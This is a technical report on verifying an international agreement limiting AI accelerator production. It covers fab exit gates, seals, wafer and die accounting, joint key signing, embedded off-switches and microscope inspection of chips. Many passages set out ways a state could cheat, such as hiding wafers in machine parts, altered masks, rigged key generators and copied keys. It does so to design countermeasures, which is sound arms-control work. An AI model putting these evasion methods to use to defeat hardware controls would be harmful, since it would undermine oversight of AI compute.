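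| Ways out | One rail line and one road | Loading docks, staff doors, waste, drains, links to other buildings |

Ten thousand undeclared accelerators would need 346 wafers, which fit in 14 carriers. Stacked without carriers, the wafers would be 27 cm high and weigh 44 kg. Once cut from the wafers, the good dies would weigh 16 kg and fit in a bucket. One car could carry the whole year's violation, so limiting vehicle size would not help.

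The agreement could make chips harder to smuggle out by banning wafer saws from the fab. Chips would then have to leave on whole wafers, which are 30 cm wide and much harder to conceal than a 2 cm die. Packaging companies usually do the sawing anyway, so the ban would disrupt the fab little. But a small saw can be hidden in a cupboard, so inspectors would have to search for one on their visits and could not assume that nobody was carrying out loose dies.

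They would also need to decide where to draw the perimeter. A missile plant has a fence with a gate, but large chipmakers often build several fabs on one campus and connect them with enclosed bridges, through which an overhead rail moves wafer carriers between buildings. Every bridge would be an exit if the perimeter surrounded only the declared line, while the products of all the fabs would pass through the gate if it surrounded the campus. For the hypothetical line, the best perimeter is probably the walls of its own building, with the bridges closed or fitted with cameras that read each carrier's number. The INF Treaty allowed one main gate and at most two other exits at each plant, and a fab could accept a similar limit if emergency doors had alarms.

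### The gate for finished wafers

All finished wafers should leave through a single cleanroom, where a wafer sorter would take each wafer out of its carrier, read its code and photograph its printed side. Software would compare the codes with the list of finished wafers and count the dies in each photograph. Sorters handle a few hundred wafers an hour, so the hypothetical line's daily output of about 66 would take less than half an hour. Inspectors could open every carrier, whereas the Americans at Votkinsk could open only eight canisters a year.

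The inspectors would then seal the carrier. One common type of seal is a loop of fibre-optic cable that passes through the door and body of a container. Closing the loop cuts some of the fibres at random, which leaves a pattern of light and dark points at the end of the cable. Inspectors photograph the pattern and compare it with a second photograph taken on arrival. Anyone who cut the loop would find it very hard to make another with the same pattern. Under the INF memorandum, cargoes of inspection equipment carried one seal from each side, and both sides examined them together. Two seals would suit wafers as well, because neither the fab nor the inspectors could break a seal and blame the other side.

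For each carrier, the gate record would contain its permanent number, the seal numbers, the 25 wafer codes, the weight, the destination and the time. The hypothetical line would fill only 960 carriers a year, while Baker reports that the IAEA checked about 25,000 seals a year in 2019 and 2020.

A seal on the door does not protect the rest of the carrier. The walls are plastic, so someone could cut through the back and weld it shut again. Inspectors could put the carrier in a metal case and seal that, or read the wafer codes again when it arrives. They should do both if the journey is long.

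Weighing is a cheap extra check on the number of wafers. Each wafer weighs about 128 grams, so a scale accurate to 10 grams would reveal a second wafer hidden in a slot. Weighing would not distinguish an accelerator wafer from a phone wafer or a blank one, because all the printed layers together weigh only a few grams, and ordinary differences in silicon thickness change the weight by about as much.

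### Everything else that leaves

**Machine parts** are the riskiest route for smuggling wafers out. Pumps, valves and chamber parts regularly leave a fab for cleaning or repair, often in large crates. Many are made to hold a 300 mm wafer, so a stack of wafers fits inside. They are also often made of aluminium, which absorbs X-rays about as strongly as silicon, so wafers inside a thick aluminium part might not show up on a scan.

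Random checks would not be enough, because one crate could carry all 346 wafers, and inspectors would have to open nine crates out of ten to have a 90% chance of finding it. They should therefore scan every crate and open any that contains a closed space the scanner cannot see into. Better still, the fab could take apart any parts with such spaces before packing them, since it would have to clean off toxic residues anyway before a repair firm accepted them.

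**Used test wafers** leave in ordinary carriers. Fabs often send them to outside companies that strip and polish them for reuse, so someone could hide a finished wafer among them under opaque film. Inspectors could require the fab to strip the films or grind the surface before a test wafer leaves. This would destroy any circuits underneath, and the polishing company would do it anyway.

**Waste** leaves in bags, drums and pipes. The fab could shred its solid waste at the gate and pass it through a screen with 1 cm holes, too small for a 2 cm die to pass through, even edge-on. Similar screens would work in drains and in the hoses that fill tank lorries with used chemicals. Scrapped production wafers should not reach the waste gate, since inspectors would already have watched the fab crush them.

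**Employees** can carry wafers out in bags or under their clothes. Every bag should go through an X-ray machine, because someone with a rucksack could carry 50 wafers at a time and take out enough for 10,000 accelerators in seven trips. Random searches are enough for wafers hidden under clothes. At one wafer per trip, taking out the same number would require 346 trips, and searching one person in 150 would give a 90% chance of catching at least one wafer. The same searches would work for loose dies, which would fit in a pocket, because someone carrying 50 at a time would need about 440 trips. A metal detector would be of little use, since a wafer contains only a very thin layer of metal.

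Inspectors should also look for photomasks at every exit. The masks are easy to recognise on an X-ray because they are flat squares of quartz in rigid boxes.

Inspectors should watch deliveries too. Baker proposes that they look for undeclared chip-making machines and their components entering a fab. They could also count the blank wafers that arrive, but this is only a rough check on wafer starts because fabs reuse test wafers.

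### Custody on the way to other plants

Most of the work of turning a wafer into accelerators happens after it passes the gate. If a van with one carrier of wafers disappeared on the way to the packaging plant, the state would gain about 720 accelerators, and the gate record would still be correct. Scher and Thiergart's approach is to locate AI chips once, for example by monitoring the fab, and then keep monitoring them. For a fab, that monitoring has to continue through every company that handles the wafers.

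Baker suggests cameras and satellite positioning in the vehicles. The invented line finishes fewer than three carriers a day, so one van could make a daily trip on a declared route. At the destination, inspectors would compare the seals with the photographs from the fab, open the carriers in clean air and read the codes on the wafers. They would also look at the printed patterns, because a thief could replace the wafers with blanks that carry the same codes. If a seal had broken by accident, the same check would show whether anything was missing.

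The wafers may make several such journeys, because different companies may do the testing and the packaging. Each site would need its own room for receiving and sealing goods. The packaging plant would need the most staff, because once a wafer is sawn into dies, its code can no longer be used to identify them. Inspectors would then have to follow trays of dies, and someone could hide the dies from a whole tray in a pocket.

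An agreement could reduce this work by limiting the number of companies that may handle covered wafers, or by requiring test and packaging on the same site as the fab. Under the second option, only finished accelerators would leave the site, and only one gate would need monitoring. But it would also force the industry to rebuild existing plants, so China would probably agree to it only for new ones.

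### A fab that also makes phone chips

If a fab made only accelerators, inspectors could simply count the wafers that left it. On mixed lines like SMIC's, an accelerator wafer could leave in a carrier labelled as phone wafers, much as an SS-20 missile could have left in an SS-25 canister.

Suppose the example fab also makes 20,000 phone wafers a month, in 800 carriers. The sorter could still examine every wafer in a few hours a day, but the fab might object because the phone wafers belong to customers outside the agreement. Photographs would show the size and number of dies on each wafer before the product went on sale. Negotiators might therefore let inspectors open only a sample of the phone-wafer carriers.

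If the fab hid 14 full carriers of accelerator wafers among the year's 9,600 phone carriers, inspectors would have to open about 1,460, or four a day, for a 90% chance of finding one. Hiding one accelerator wafer in each of 346 phone carriers would make detection easier, because inspectors would have to open only about 64 for the same chance, provided they looked at every wafer inside. A better compromise would be to have the sorter examine all the carriers and report only whether the die size matched the label, so that inspectors never saw the photographs of phone wafers that passed.

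Die size would not distinguish an accelerator from an equally large server processor. To tell them apart, the software would have to compare the visible pattern of the top layer with a reference photograph of each declared design.

### Features and the gate

Even a gate that recorded every wafer perfectly would reveal almost nothing about governance features. Wafers made with the altered mask, which leaves out the connection to the licence check, have the same size, weight and number of dies as the approved ones. The missing connection is a tiny wire that may lie under a dozen other layers, and the sorter's camera images only the top of the wafer. An X-ray machine that could find the missing wire would need hours to scan a small area, and inspectors would have to know where to look.

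Inspectors could not check the secret keys at the gate either, because the test house may not have written them yet. They would still need the die count at the packaging plant to learn how many accelerators the wafers will become. Scher and colleagues mention that monitors outside a data centre can get clues about its work from its power use, heat and network traffic. A fab offers fewer such clues because its air filters, pumps and cooling run day and night, and they use almost as much power when the line is half empty as when it is full.

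### Staff and cost

The American team at Votkinsk needed many kinds of staff. By the autumn of 1988 it included 23 employees of a contractor, among them engineers, electronics technicians, interpreters, medical assistants and cooks. Later, inspectors with other jobs also took turns watching the gate in 12-hour shifts.

The invented fab would need a similar number. Staffing one post around the clock takes about five people, allowing for leave. With posts at the wafer room, the goods and waste gate, the staff exit and the control room, the fab would need 20 people on shifts and perhaps 10 more to maintain equipment, interpret and manage. A test house and a packaging plant with two posts each might need 15 people apiece, bringing the total to 60. At an assumed $300,000 per person, they would cost $18 million a year, or about $26 per accelerator. Equipment and housing would add to this, but staff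 costs alone are unlikely to be a serious obstacle for products that sell for thousands of dollars.

Inspectors on long postings can become close to the people they monitor. The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* describes lasting friendships and even marriages between the two sides. Good relations help when a seal breaks or a scanner fails, but they may also make inspectors reluctant to report the people they live among. To limit this risk, a fab agreement should let each country rotate its own inspectors when it wishes, with seven days' notice, as the INF memorandum did.

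Baker's cost estimates cover the disruption that inspections cause. He estimates that nuclear inspections cost about 0.002% of the world's economic output, assuming that nuclear power accounts for 0.4% of output and each plant loses two days of production a year. His estimate for AI chips is 0.006%, which pessimistically assumes that they generate all of the world's output. He assumes that a violation requires 10,000 chips for a year, so inspectors would have to examine about 23 of every 100,000 chips annually for a 90% chance of detecting it. He also assumes that each examination takes 100 chips out of use for a day.

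That calculation is about examining chips in data centres. For fabs, Baker assumes that inspectors can verify production without interrupting it, and he warns that the costs could otherwise be much higher. The hypothetical line would lose about 1,900 accelerators for each day it stopped. Portal monitoring fits his assumption better than most kinds of inspection because it checks wafers after they have left the line. Wafers take three months to make, so an hour's delay at the gate matters little. Commercial damage would come mainly from delays to urgent repairs, since a scanner that stood idle while inspectors examined its broken part could hold up hundreds of wafers. Inspectors should therefore be available to check outgoing machine parts at any hour, and the fab should keep spares of the most important ones.

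## Supervising the keys installed at wafer test and packaging

A state would gain much less by smuggling wafers out of the fab if each die needed a key to run and stayed locked until both the fab and the inspectors had signed for it.

The same step gives each chip its identity. Dies printed from one mask set are alike until a tester writes identifying data into each one or reads out a trait that distinguishes it. Attestation, location checks and most licence checks require a chip to prove its identity.

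### How a chip gets its key

The secret (or private) key in a chip's root of trust has a matching public key that anyone can use to check the chip's signatures. A certificate is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a genuine chip, so whoever can sign certificates decides which chips count as genuine.

OpenTitan's *Device Provisioning* describes the procedure for an open-source root of trust:

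1. At wafer test, the needles touch the die and the tester sends a code that takes it out of its locked "raw" state. The tester checks the circuits, writes an identification number into fuses (memory that it can write only once), stores further unlock codes and can lock the die again for the journey.
2. After packaging, a second tester unlocks the chip, tests it again and switches it to its production state, which closes the test modes.
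3. The chip generates its own secrets, or receives them from a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that signs with its keys without revealing them.
4. The module signs a certificate for the chip's public key.
5. The certificate goes into a register, where buyers can look it up. The register also lists certificates that the issuer has cancelled.

CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* gives a similar sequence for Caliptra, the other open design. Fuses record each stage, so a chip can never return to an earlier one. A tester can put a chip into a final "scrap" state at any time without a code, which erases the chip's secrets.

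OpenTitan's design does not rely on the fab or the packaging company to keep secrets. The only equipment it relies on at the factory is the chip and the server with the security module. But it does rely on the two companies not conspiring to defeat the check that a chip is genuine. That is reasonable for private firms in different countries, but a government could order a national fab and its packaging company to collude, so an agreement needs a procedure that works even if they do.

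### Who could copy the key

If a security module supplies the key, whoever controls the module can keep a copy, and the copy leaves no trace on the chip. So neither the fab nor the inspectors would accept a module run by the other.

If the chip generates the key from random electrical noise and stores it in fuses, nobody at the factory needs to see it. Bellemare notes that Apple's Secure Enclave creates its root of trust this way, but rejects the method for his own purposes because someone with the right microscope can read fuses.

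The designer could also rig the random-number generator. If it had only 40 bits of real randomness, at least two of the 1.54 million good dies that the invented line makes in a year would probably have the same key, and the duplicate would appear in the register. A better-rigged generator would produce each key by scrambling the die's serial number with a secret that only the designer knew. It would never repeat a key and would pass every statistical test, so inspectors could find it only by examining the design.

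A **physical unclonable function** (PUF) derives the key from tiny, uncontrollable differences between transistors that are supposed to be identical. The chip derives the same key each time it powers on, so it does not have to store the key. The manufacturer can neither choose nor predict the key, and Bellemare writes that probing most PUFs should destroy it. Heat and voltage disturb the reading, so the chip has to correct errors. Simple PUFs that produce a key are already in wide commercial use, but machine-learning attacks have broken more elaborate ones that answer large numbers of different challenges. A dishonest factory could also replace the PUF with a circuit whose output it knows, and inspectors would have to catch the substitution on the masks.

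For an agreement between rivals, a PUF looks best if engineers can make it reliable enough, and on-chip generation is the fallback. If the key is generated on the chip, inspectors could reduce the risk of a rigged generator by combining a random number of their own with the one the chip produces. Their number would have to reach the chip through a cable that nobody could tap. Encryption would not protect it, because a designer who could predict the chip's random numbers could also predict its encryption keys.

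### At wafer test, after packaging, or both

The hypothetical line produces about 4,200 good dies a day, and about 154,000 a year end up in failed packages. If dies received their final certificates at wafer test, someone would have to cancel the certificates of all those that ended up in failed packages. The dies would also be ready to run when they left the test house, so a thief could build working accelerators from a stolen tray.

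If the factory waited until after packaging, it would need only about 694,000 certificates a year, all for working accelerators. But 1.54 million anonymous dies would then pass from one company to another, and an accomplice could swap dies without leaving a trace.

Two stages avoid both problems. At wafer test, each good die would generate its private key, and its public key would go into the register beside its wafer code and position. The tester would then lock the die. After packaging, the two dies would prove their identities, and the signers would issue one certificate that named both and unlocked the accelerator. OpenTitan also works in two stages, but it writes only an identification number at wafer test and blocks the most important secrets until later. Anyone with a tester could write the same number into a second die, so an agreement would need each die to have its private key at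 wafer test.

Some dies will fail after receiving a key. If a package failed beyond repair, the tester would put both of its dies into the scrap state, inspectors would read that state back, and the plant would crush the package. A package awaiting repair would stay locked.

If the fab sent untested wafers to a contract test house, the first stage would happen there, and until then inspectors would have to rely on wafer codes and seals. If the fab sold tested dies to another packaging company, the dies would ship locked and the second stage would happen at the buyer's plant. A plant without inspectors could assemble accelerators but not activate them.

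### An unkeyed chip must not compute

The method depends on chips being unable to do useful work without a key. A register alone does not ensure this. In the scheme described by *ICtoken* (2024), the designer enrols each chip after manufacture. Chips that a factory makes in secret never enter the register, so nobody can sell them under the designer's brand. That would hurt a counterfeiter, but a government could use the unregistered chips itself. *ICtoken* therefore also relies on circuits that keep such chips from working.

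Testing makes the condition hard to meet, because the tester has to run a die before anyone knows whether it should get a key. According to OpenTitan's *Device Life Cycle*, a raw chip can do almost nothing except accept an unlock code. The code is the same for every chip, and once a chip accepts it, the processor and all the debugging functions work. OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation* explains that the design limits a chip to 24 changes of state, including failed attempts, to prevent anyone from guessing a code by trial and error. The limit does not stop a fab that already knows the code.

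An accelerator's test mode should be useless for AI. At wafer test, the die could run short test patterns with its memory and chip-to-chip connections switched off. The package has to run at full speed in the final test, so the signers could issue a permit for a few hours of operation.

Engineers have worked on locked chips for years, mainly to stop factories from making extra copies for themselves. *COMA* (2019) reviews several such schemes, including some in which the test plant gets a key that works for testing but cannot activate the chip. One family of methods, called logic locking, adds gates to the circuit. *Implementing Homomorphic Encryption-Based Logic Locking in System-on-Chip Designs* (2026) gives the example of gates that invert a signal unless the right key bit is present, so a chip with the wrong key produces wrong answers. It adds that researchers have found attacks on many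 of these schemes, and that some attacks use software to work out the key. A more basic problem at a national fab is that logic locking is meant to protect the designer from a dishonest factory, but here the designer knows the key and may be helping the factory.

### Petrie's embedded off-switches

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes a lock with no single weak point. The designer scatters thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each controls a simple operation that the chip cannot do without, such as an addition or the routing of data to the left or right. A block works like this:

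1. When the chip powers on, the block's "usage allowance" is zero and its operation is disabled.
2. The block generates a random 128-bit number and sends it to the licence issuer, probably through the chip's owner.
3. The issuer signs the number with a private key and returns the signature as a licence.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key that is part of its circuit. If the signature is valid, the allowance rises by a set amount.
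5. Each operation lowers the allowance by one, and at zero the block stops working.

An owner cannot reuse an old licence, because the number changes with each licence. Petrie calculates that after 36 trillion licences, the chance that a new number matches an old one is about 1 in 10²⁵.

The signature check takes up most of a block. Engineers have published a circuit for it with fewer than 9,000 gates, which Petrie converts to about 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would add 0.5% to the transistor count of an Nvidia H100, or 0.7% to that of the hypothetical accelerator, which has 56 billion transistors.

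In this main version, the chip contains no secret, so the factory has no key to inject and a thief has no key to extract. Inspectors could read the public key in the approved layout and check it on the masks. To run the chip without a licence, someone would have to bypass most of the blocks without damaging the logic around them. Petrie argues that the most common tools for rewiring a finished chip, which use a beam of ions, are too coarse for circuits below 7 nm. SMIC's 7 nm-class chips are at the edge of that range, so the argument is weaker for them.

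He also suggests building several kinds of block into each chip, in case one turns out to have a flaw:

- One kind replaces the random number with a counter. Two thousand one-time memory bits would be enough for daily licences over five years.
- A second kind replaces public-key signatures, which quantum computers may one day break, with a 256-bit secret that the chip and the issuer share.
- A third uses no cryptography. It stores 10,000 random bits, and each licence must contain 50 of them that the block picks. After 100 licences, up to half the bits would be exposed, and an attacker who had to guess the other 25 at one try per second would need about a year.

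The second and third kinds bring back key injection, because someone has to write the secrets into the chip and the issuer has to keep copies.

Petrie wants to prevent the unauthorised use of more than 10,000 chips, which is close to the detection goal suggested for the invented line. But the main adversary he considers is a secret billion-dollar project without a state behind it. He treats a state that may control the chips' design and manufacture as a harder case, and this is the normal case at a national fab.

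The licence requests could also worry data-centre owners, since each sends a message out of a building that may be isolated for security. Petrie estimates that each chip would send about 10 kilobytes of data. That is enough for several hundred blocks with 128-bit numbers, but 10,000 such blocks would send 160 kilobytes.

The blocks also do not identify the chip, so an owner could leave a declared accelerator switched off and submit the numbers of a hidden one instead. The issuer would still know how many accelerators could be running, but not which ones. Identity matters even more in simpler schemes. Petrie's earlier proposal, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024), warns that if chips have no identity, or one that is easy to change, a single licence could run thousands of chips.

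### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a design that concentrates the controls in a "guarantee processor", which monitors the accelerator and checks its activity against agreed rules. The rules can change only if enough of the named parties approve. A surrounding enclosure reveals tampering or, in a stronger version, disables the accelerator when someone tries to break in.

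Manufacturers can build the guarantee processor into the accelerator's die. The same masks then print both, so nobody can divert dies before the processor is added. Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of work on this version until older accelerators no longer mattered for leading AI models. Manufacturers could add a separate processor to existing accelerators sooner, and this might be the only way to govern the old TSMC dies in Huawei's stockpile. But an owner could disconnect a separate processor more easily, and inspectors would have to make sure every accelerator received one.

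*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests that someone other than the manufacturer should test every guarantee processor, and that chips should be assigned to test sites at random. Random assignment would also help with ordinary key injection, because a fab that had made a batch of rigged dies could not be sure of sending them to a test site that had agreed to ignore the problem.

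### What engineers have built

Chipmakers routinely install keys in their chips. According to Ansari, Nvidia's H100 leaves the factory with keys in its fuses, accepts only signed firmware and can attest to its state. Factories can also ship chips with some features locked, as Intel has done with processors whose extra features customers unlock by buying a licence.

The stronger locks are still mostly designs. Petrie cites working circuits for the parts of a security block but reports no prototype of the whole. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures an accelerator's power use from outside. In April 2026, Ansari listed embedded off-switches among the mechanisms that still needed research, and found no prototype of a system that requires several parties to sign before a training run can start. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and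 colleagues, 2025), which drew on a workshop with hardware-security researchers, lists protection against physical attacks, possibly by states, as an open problem.

Inspectors could therefore supervise identities on new chips fairly soon after designers included a suitable root of trust. They could not yet rely on a lock to keep a government from using stolen dies, so they would still need the wafer counts and the gate.

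### Signing certificates jointly

The agreement could require two signatures on each certificate, one from a module that the fab controls and one from a module that the inspectors control, so that neither side could issue certificates alone. Both modules' public keys would be built into the chip's circuits, and the chip would unlock only if both signatures were valid. OpenTitan's *Device Attestation* describes a similar scheme, in which the chip's maker endorses the chip's identity and a later owner can, but need not, add an endorsement.

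At wafer test, the procedure could run as follows:

1. A camera reads the wafer code, and both sides record which die is under the needles.
2. The die generates its private key and sends out the public key through a cable that both sides have examined and sealed.
3. Each module checks that neither the die's position nor its public key is already in the register, and then signs.
4. Each side adds the entry to its own copy of the register. Every entry includes a hash of the one before, so neither side can change an old entry without the other noticing.

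After packaging, the two dies in each accelerator would prove their identities by signing a fresh random number, and the modules would then sign the final certificate. The hypothetical production line would need about four joint signatures a minute, which is a light load for such modules. The private keys would never leave the dies, so neither side would learn them.

Each side may suspect that the other's module spies or hides a second function. The fab could pick one of several identical modules to take apart, as with the scanners at the gate. The agreement should also require a spare module on site and set a deadline, perhaps a day, for signing or explaining a refusal, so that a dispute like the one over CargoScan could not hold up production for long.

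The parties could give a third signing key to a neutral state and accept any two of the three signatures. The inspectors could then no longer stop production by walking out, but the fab and the neutral state could issue certificates without them. Requiring signatures from both the fab and the inspectors, with a strict deadline, seems safer for a first agreement.

Firmware updates, like certificates, should need two signatures. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that a chip's designer normally has the authority to sign firmware updates and could abuse it. An update that ignored the lock would make the certificates pointless. According to the CHIPS Alliance guide, Caliptra's fuses have room for 16 firmware-signing keys and 8 keys that can reopen debugging. Inspectors should read all 24 places before the tester locks the fuses, because one unexpected key could let its holder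 sign firmware or reopen debugging. OpenTitan also lets its makers reopen a chip that a customer has returned as faulty, so the agreement should require the version of OpenTitan's production state that permanently rules this out.

### Fear of a foreign off-switch

The producing state will worry that inspectors could shut down its computers, which Ansari regards as the main objection to remote disablement. The fear is justified if chips need regular licences, because anyone whose signature is required can refuse to give it. Requiring the state's signature as well would stop the inspectors from licensing a chip alone, but they could still withhold a licence. The state could not build up a reserve either, because in Petrie's design the allowance returns to zero when the power goes off. A data centre that lost power during a diplomatic crisis could therefore not restart.

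An agreement that only needs to count accelerators could use a permanent permit to avoid the problem. The chip would need the inspectors' consent only once, at the factory. Engineers could build this by changing Petrie's blocks to accept a certificate that doesn't expire. At each start, a block would send a random number to the root of trust on its own die, which would sign the number with the die's private key. The block would check that signature and the certificate, and no message would leave the building. Petrie does not propose this version, so engineers would have to design and test it.

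The inspectors would give up the power to stop an accelerator that the state later used for something forbidden. If the agreement is meant to provide that power, no arrangement of keys will remove a state's fear that its accelerators could be disabled. The best the negotiators could do is make the fear mutual by putting the same circuits in every party's accelerators. They could also limit when anyone may use the power. Aarne and Petrie distinguish fixed rules that bind every chip equally from a discretionary power to disable particular chips, and a state would probably find the fixed rules easier to accept.

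### Fear of duplicate identities

Inspectors have the opposite worry, that one certificate might serve several accelerators. The fab could connect a small computer to the tester in place of a die. The computer would generate a key pair, the modules would sign a certificate for it, and the fab could then copy the private key as often as it liked. OpenTitan tries to prevent this with a secret check that only real chips and the security module can pass, but a designer working with the fab would know how to imitate it. The camera and the sealed cable are better protection. Inspectors could also retest randomly chosen dies on their own machine.

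The state could also take apart a finished accelerator, read the private keys from its fuses and write them into stolen dies whose fuses were still blank. If permits were permanent, one successful extraction could unlock thousands of dies. Attestation in data centres would not expose copies that were kept in a hidden building and never answered a challenge. The risk of copied keys is the strongest reason to prefer a PUF, since nobody can write one die's physical differences into another. If PUFs proved too unreliable, the remaining options would be to accept this risk or use renewable licences, which the producing state would resist.

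### Balancing certificates against chips

Over a year with no change in stocks, the register for the invented line should agree with the die account.

| Entry | Number |
|---|---|
| Dies given an identity at wafer test | 1,542,000 |
| Packages assembled from them | 771,000 |
| Packages that fail, with both identities cancelled | 77,000 |
| Accelerator certificates issued | 694,000 |

In practice, the inspectors would also have to count the dies that are between the two stages. If transport and assembly took three weeks, about 89,000 dies would be between stages at any time.

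The photographs of the tape frames are an independent check on the first figure, because every gap should match a die with an identity. Suppose the register listed 128,900 new identities in a month and the photographs showed 128,500 gaps. Most likely, 400 dies received a key and then failed a later test, so they should still be on the tape. Inspectors could look up their positions, put the dies into the scrap state and cancel their identities. Blank pieces of silicon at those positions would mean that someone had removed the dies.

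A shortage of identities would be more worrying, because it would mean that dies had left the tape before anyone installed their keys. Identities that never reached the final test would also be more worrying. In both cases, the state would still have to break the locks on the missing dies before using them.

The inspectors should treat surplus certificates as the most urgent finding, because an accelerator with a valid certificate works immediately. A few might belong to packages that someone dropped after the final test, and the plant could show the inspectors the broken pieces. But with a sound random-number generator, two accelerators would practically never have the same private key by accident, so even one such pair would point to a rigged design or deliberate copying.

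All these figures would still agree if the fab had used the altered mask that leaves out the connection to the licence check. The root of trust on those dies would generate keys and sign messages as usual, and the modules would certify them. Inspectors would have to examine the accelerators themselves to find the missing connection.

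## Examining finished chips for the agreed features

Inspectors could detect the missing connection by starting an accelerator without a permit. If it ran at full speed, its licence check would not be working. In the earlier example, where the fab uses the altered mask on every tenth wafer, testing 29 randomly chosen accelerators would give inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one that is faulty.

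A test like this catches missing or broken features, but it would not catch a licence check that works normally until the owner sends a secret signal to switch it off. To find such a bypass, inspectors have to examine the chip's circuits, which can take weeks per chip instead of minutes.

### Why approved masks and valid signatures are not enough

A fab that uses the approved masks can still alter a circuit by changing the doping, the impurities added to control how silicon conducts. Dorschel and colleagues cite research in which such changes left no obvious mark in microscope images.

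Inspectors cannot rely on an accelerator's signed statement about itself, because a circuit could be built to sign the answer they expect, even if it is false. Bellemare therefore lists "proof of fabrication", a way to check that a chip matches its published design, among the open challenges for secure chips.

Firmware has a similar problem, because the first program to run at start-up measures the firmware and reports a hash of it, and a malicious version could simply report the approved hash. The factory often writes this program into memory that nobody can update. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that inspectors may have to expose that memory and read it under a microscope. They would also have to confirm that the rest of the chip depends on the root of trust, because a fab could include a genuine one as a decoy.

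### Tests on a running accelerator

The cheapest examination leaves the accelerator undamaged and works on any manufacturing process. Inspectors would mount the accelerator on their own board, since the fab controls what its own testers report. They could then run these tests on each of its two dies:

- They send a random number and check the signed reply against the register.
- They start the die with no permit, with an expired one and with a forged one. It should refuse to run at full speed each time.
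- They give it a valid permit and check that it slows down or stops when the permit runs out. If permits are permanent, they skip this test.
- They try to load firmware without the required signatures.
- They measure its computing speed and its connections to other chips, and compare the results with the declaration.

The series might take half an hour, most of it automatic, and the plant could sell the accelerator afterwards.

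Inspectors cannot test every possible input. If a bypass responded to one particular 64-bit number, a tester that tried a billion numbers a second would need almost 600 years to go through them all.

*An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (Trippel, Shin and colleagues, 2019) explains why electrical tests can miss added circuits. Functional tests try many inputs, so they work best when an added circuit has a simple trigger. Other tests measure power use or timing, and work best when the circuit is large enough to affect them. But researchers had already designed a circuit, called A2, that was both small and hard to trigger.

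Designers can make it harder to add a hidden circuit by filling the empty space around sensitive wires. Trippel and colleagues analysed more than 60 layouts of three circuits with defences of this kind. Some had no effect, and others still left tens to thousands of ways to add a hidden circuit.

### Infrared light through the back of the die

Silicon is transparent to infrared light, so inspectors can photograph a die's circuits through its back. *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (Huang, 2023) describes doing this with a lightly modified digital camera and a light source of about 1,050 nm. The method leaves the chip intact and on its circuit board. Inspectors would have to remove an accelerator's cooler and any metal lid, so an examination would probably take an hour or two.

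The camera shows features down to about a micron. At the density assumed for the hypothetical accelerator, a square micron contains 70 transistors, so inspectors could not see individual gates. They could see whether the root of trust and other large blocks had the right size, shape and position. Comparing the photograph with one of an approved die would reveal a missing block or a large addition, but not a cut wire.

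A finer but much slower optical method is to press a small silicon lens against the back of the die and scan the die point by point. *Rapid mapping of digital integrated circuit logic gates via multi-spectral backside imaging* (2016) estimated that conventional scanners would need between several hours and tens of days to cover a whole chip.

### X-rays

X-rays can show the wiring inside a chip in three dimensions. The sharpest images come from ptychography, in which a narrow beam scans the chip in overlapping spots and a computer reconstructs the structure from how each spot scatters the beam. For flat objects such as chips, researchers use a variant called laminography, in which the sample turns on a tilted axis.

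Holler and colleagues used X-ray ptychography to image chips made with 16 nm technology at a resolution of 18.9 nm, according to *Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale imaging of integrated circuits* (2023). That paper presents a neural network that made the image reconstruction up to 9.57 times faster. In 2024, a team at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland imaged a small piece of a commercial 7 nm-class chip at a resolution of about 4 nm, so the method can resolve the circuits of such chips.

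The difficulty with X-ray imaging is covering enough of the chip. *Upscaling X-ray nanoimaging to macroscopic specimens* cites three-dimensional images of chips at 15 nm resolution, but only of small regions that researchers had cut out. It also cites a resolution of 18 nm through 300 microns of silicon. A die at full wafer thickness is more than twice as thick, and a finished accelerator adds memory, solder and more wiring. Inspectors would probably have to remove the die and thin it, which would destroy the accelerator even if the circuits survived.

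They would also need a suitable X-ray source. *Design of a 3000-pixel transition-edge sensor x-ray spectrometer for microcircuit tomography* (2022) explains that ptychography at around 10 nm typically requires a synchrotron, a particle accelerator the size of a large building. It also describes a tabletop alternative under development, in which an electron microscope's beam strikes a metal layer to produce X-rays. *A tabletop X-ray tomography instrument for nanometer-scale imaging* (Levine, Alpert and colleagues, 2023) reports using an instrument of this type to image part of a 130 nm chip without cutting the region out. A 7 nm-class chip has far finer detail. For now, X-rays would suit a second look at a few suspicious spots better than routine inspection.

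### Electron microscopes

To see individual logic cells over a larger area, laboratories grind or etch the chip down, which destroys it, and photograph each exposed layer with a scanning electron microscope.

The best public experiment, *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023), compared four real chips with their layouts. The chips were made on 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm processes and contained about 3.4 million cells in total. One team made ten changes per chip by adding or replacing logic cells. The other team had to find the changes without knowing where they were.

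Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that the researchers could not alter finished chips, so they altered the design files to create mismatches with the chips. The second team removed the silicon from the back of each chip and photographed the bottom layer, which contains the cells. Software aligned thousands of images with the layout and compared each cell with others of the same type.

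| Process | Area imaged | Microscope time | Changes found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 2.1 mm² | 34 hours | 10 of 10 | 136 |
| 65 nm | 1.8 mm² | 23 hours | 10 of 10 | 6 |
| 40 nm | 1.1 mm² | 53 hours | 10 of 10 | 15 |
| 28 nm | 1.0 mm² | 36 hours | 7 of 10 | 360 |

The three missed changes were all replaced cells on the 28 nm chip. Dust and debris caused 161 of the false alarms, and on the smallest chip a single hair could cover a whole row of cells. The researchers expect better results from a clean room and from microscopes built for photographing chips.

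The experiment is encouraging for verifying an agreement, but it was easier than the real task. The first team placed its changes at random, whereas a cheater would choose the ones that are hardest to see. The images also showed only the cells, not the wires above them, so this procedure would have missed the altered mask in the example, which removes a wire. Inspectors would also have to photograph the metal layers to check the wires.

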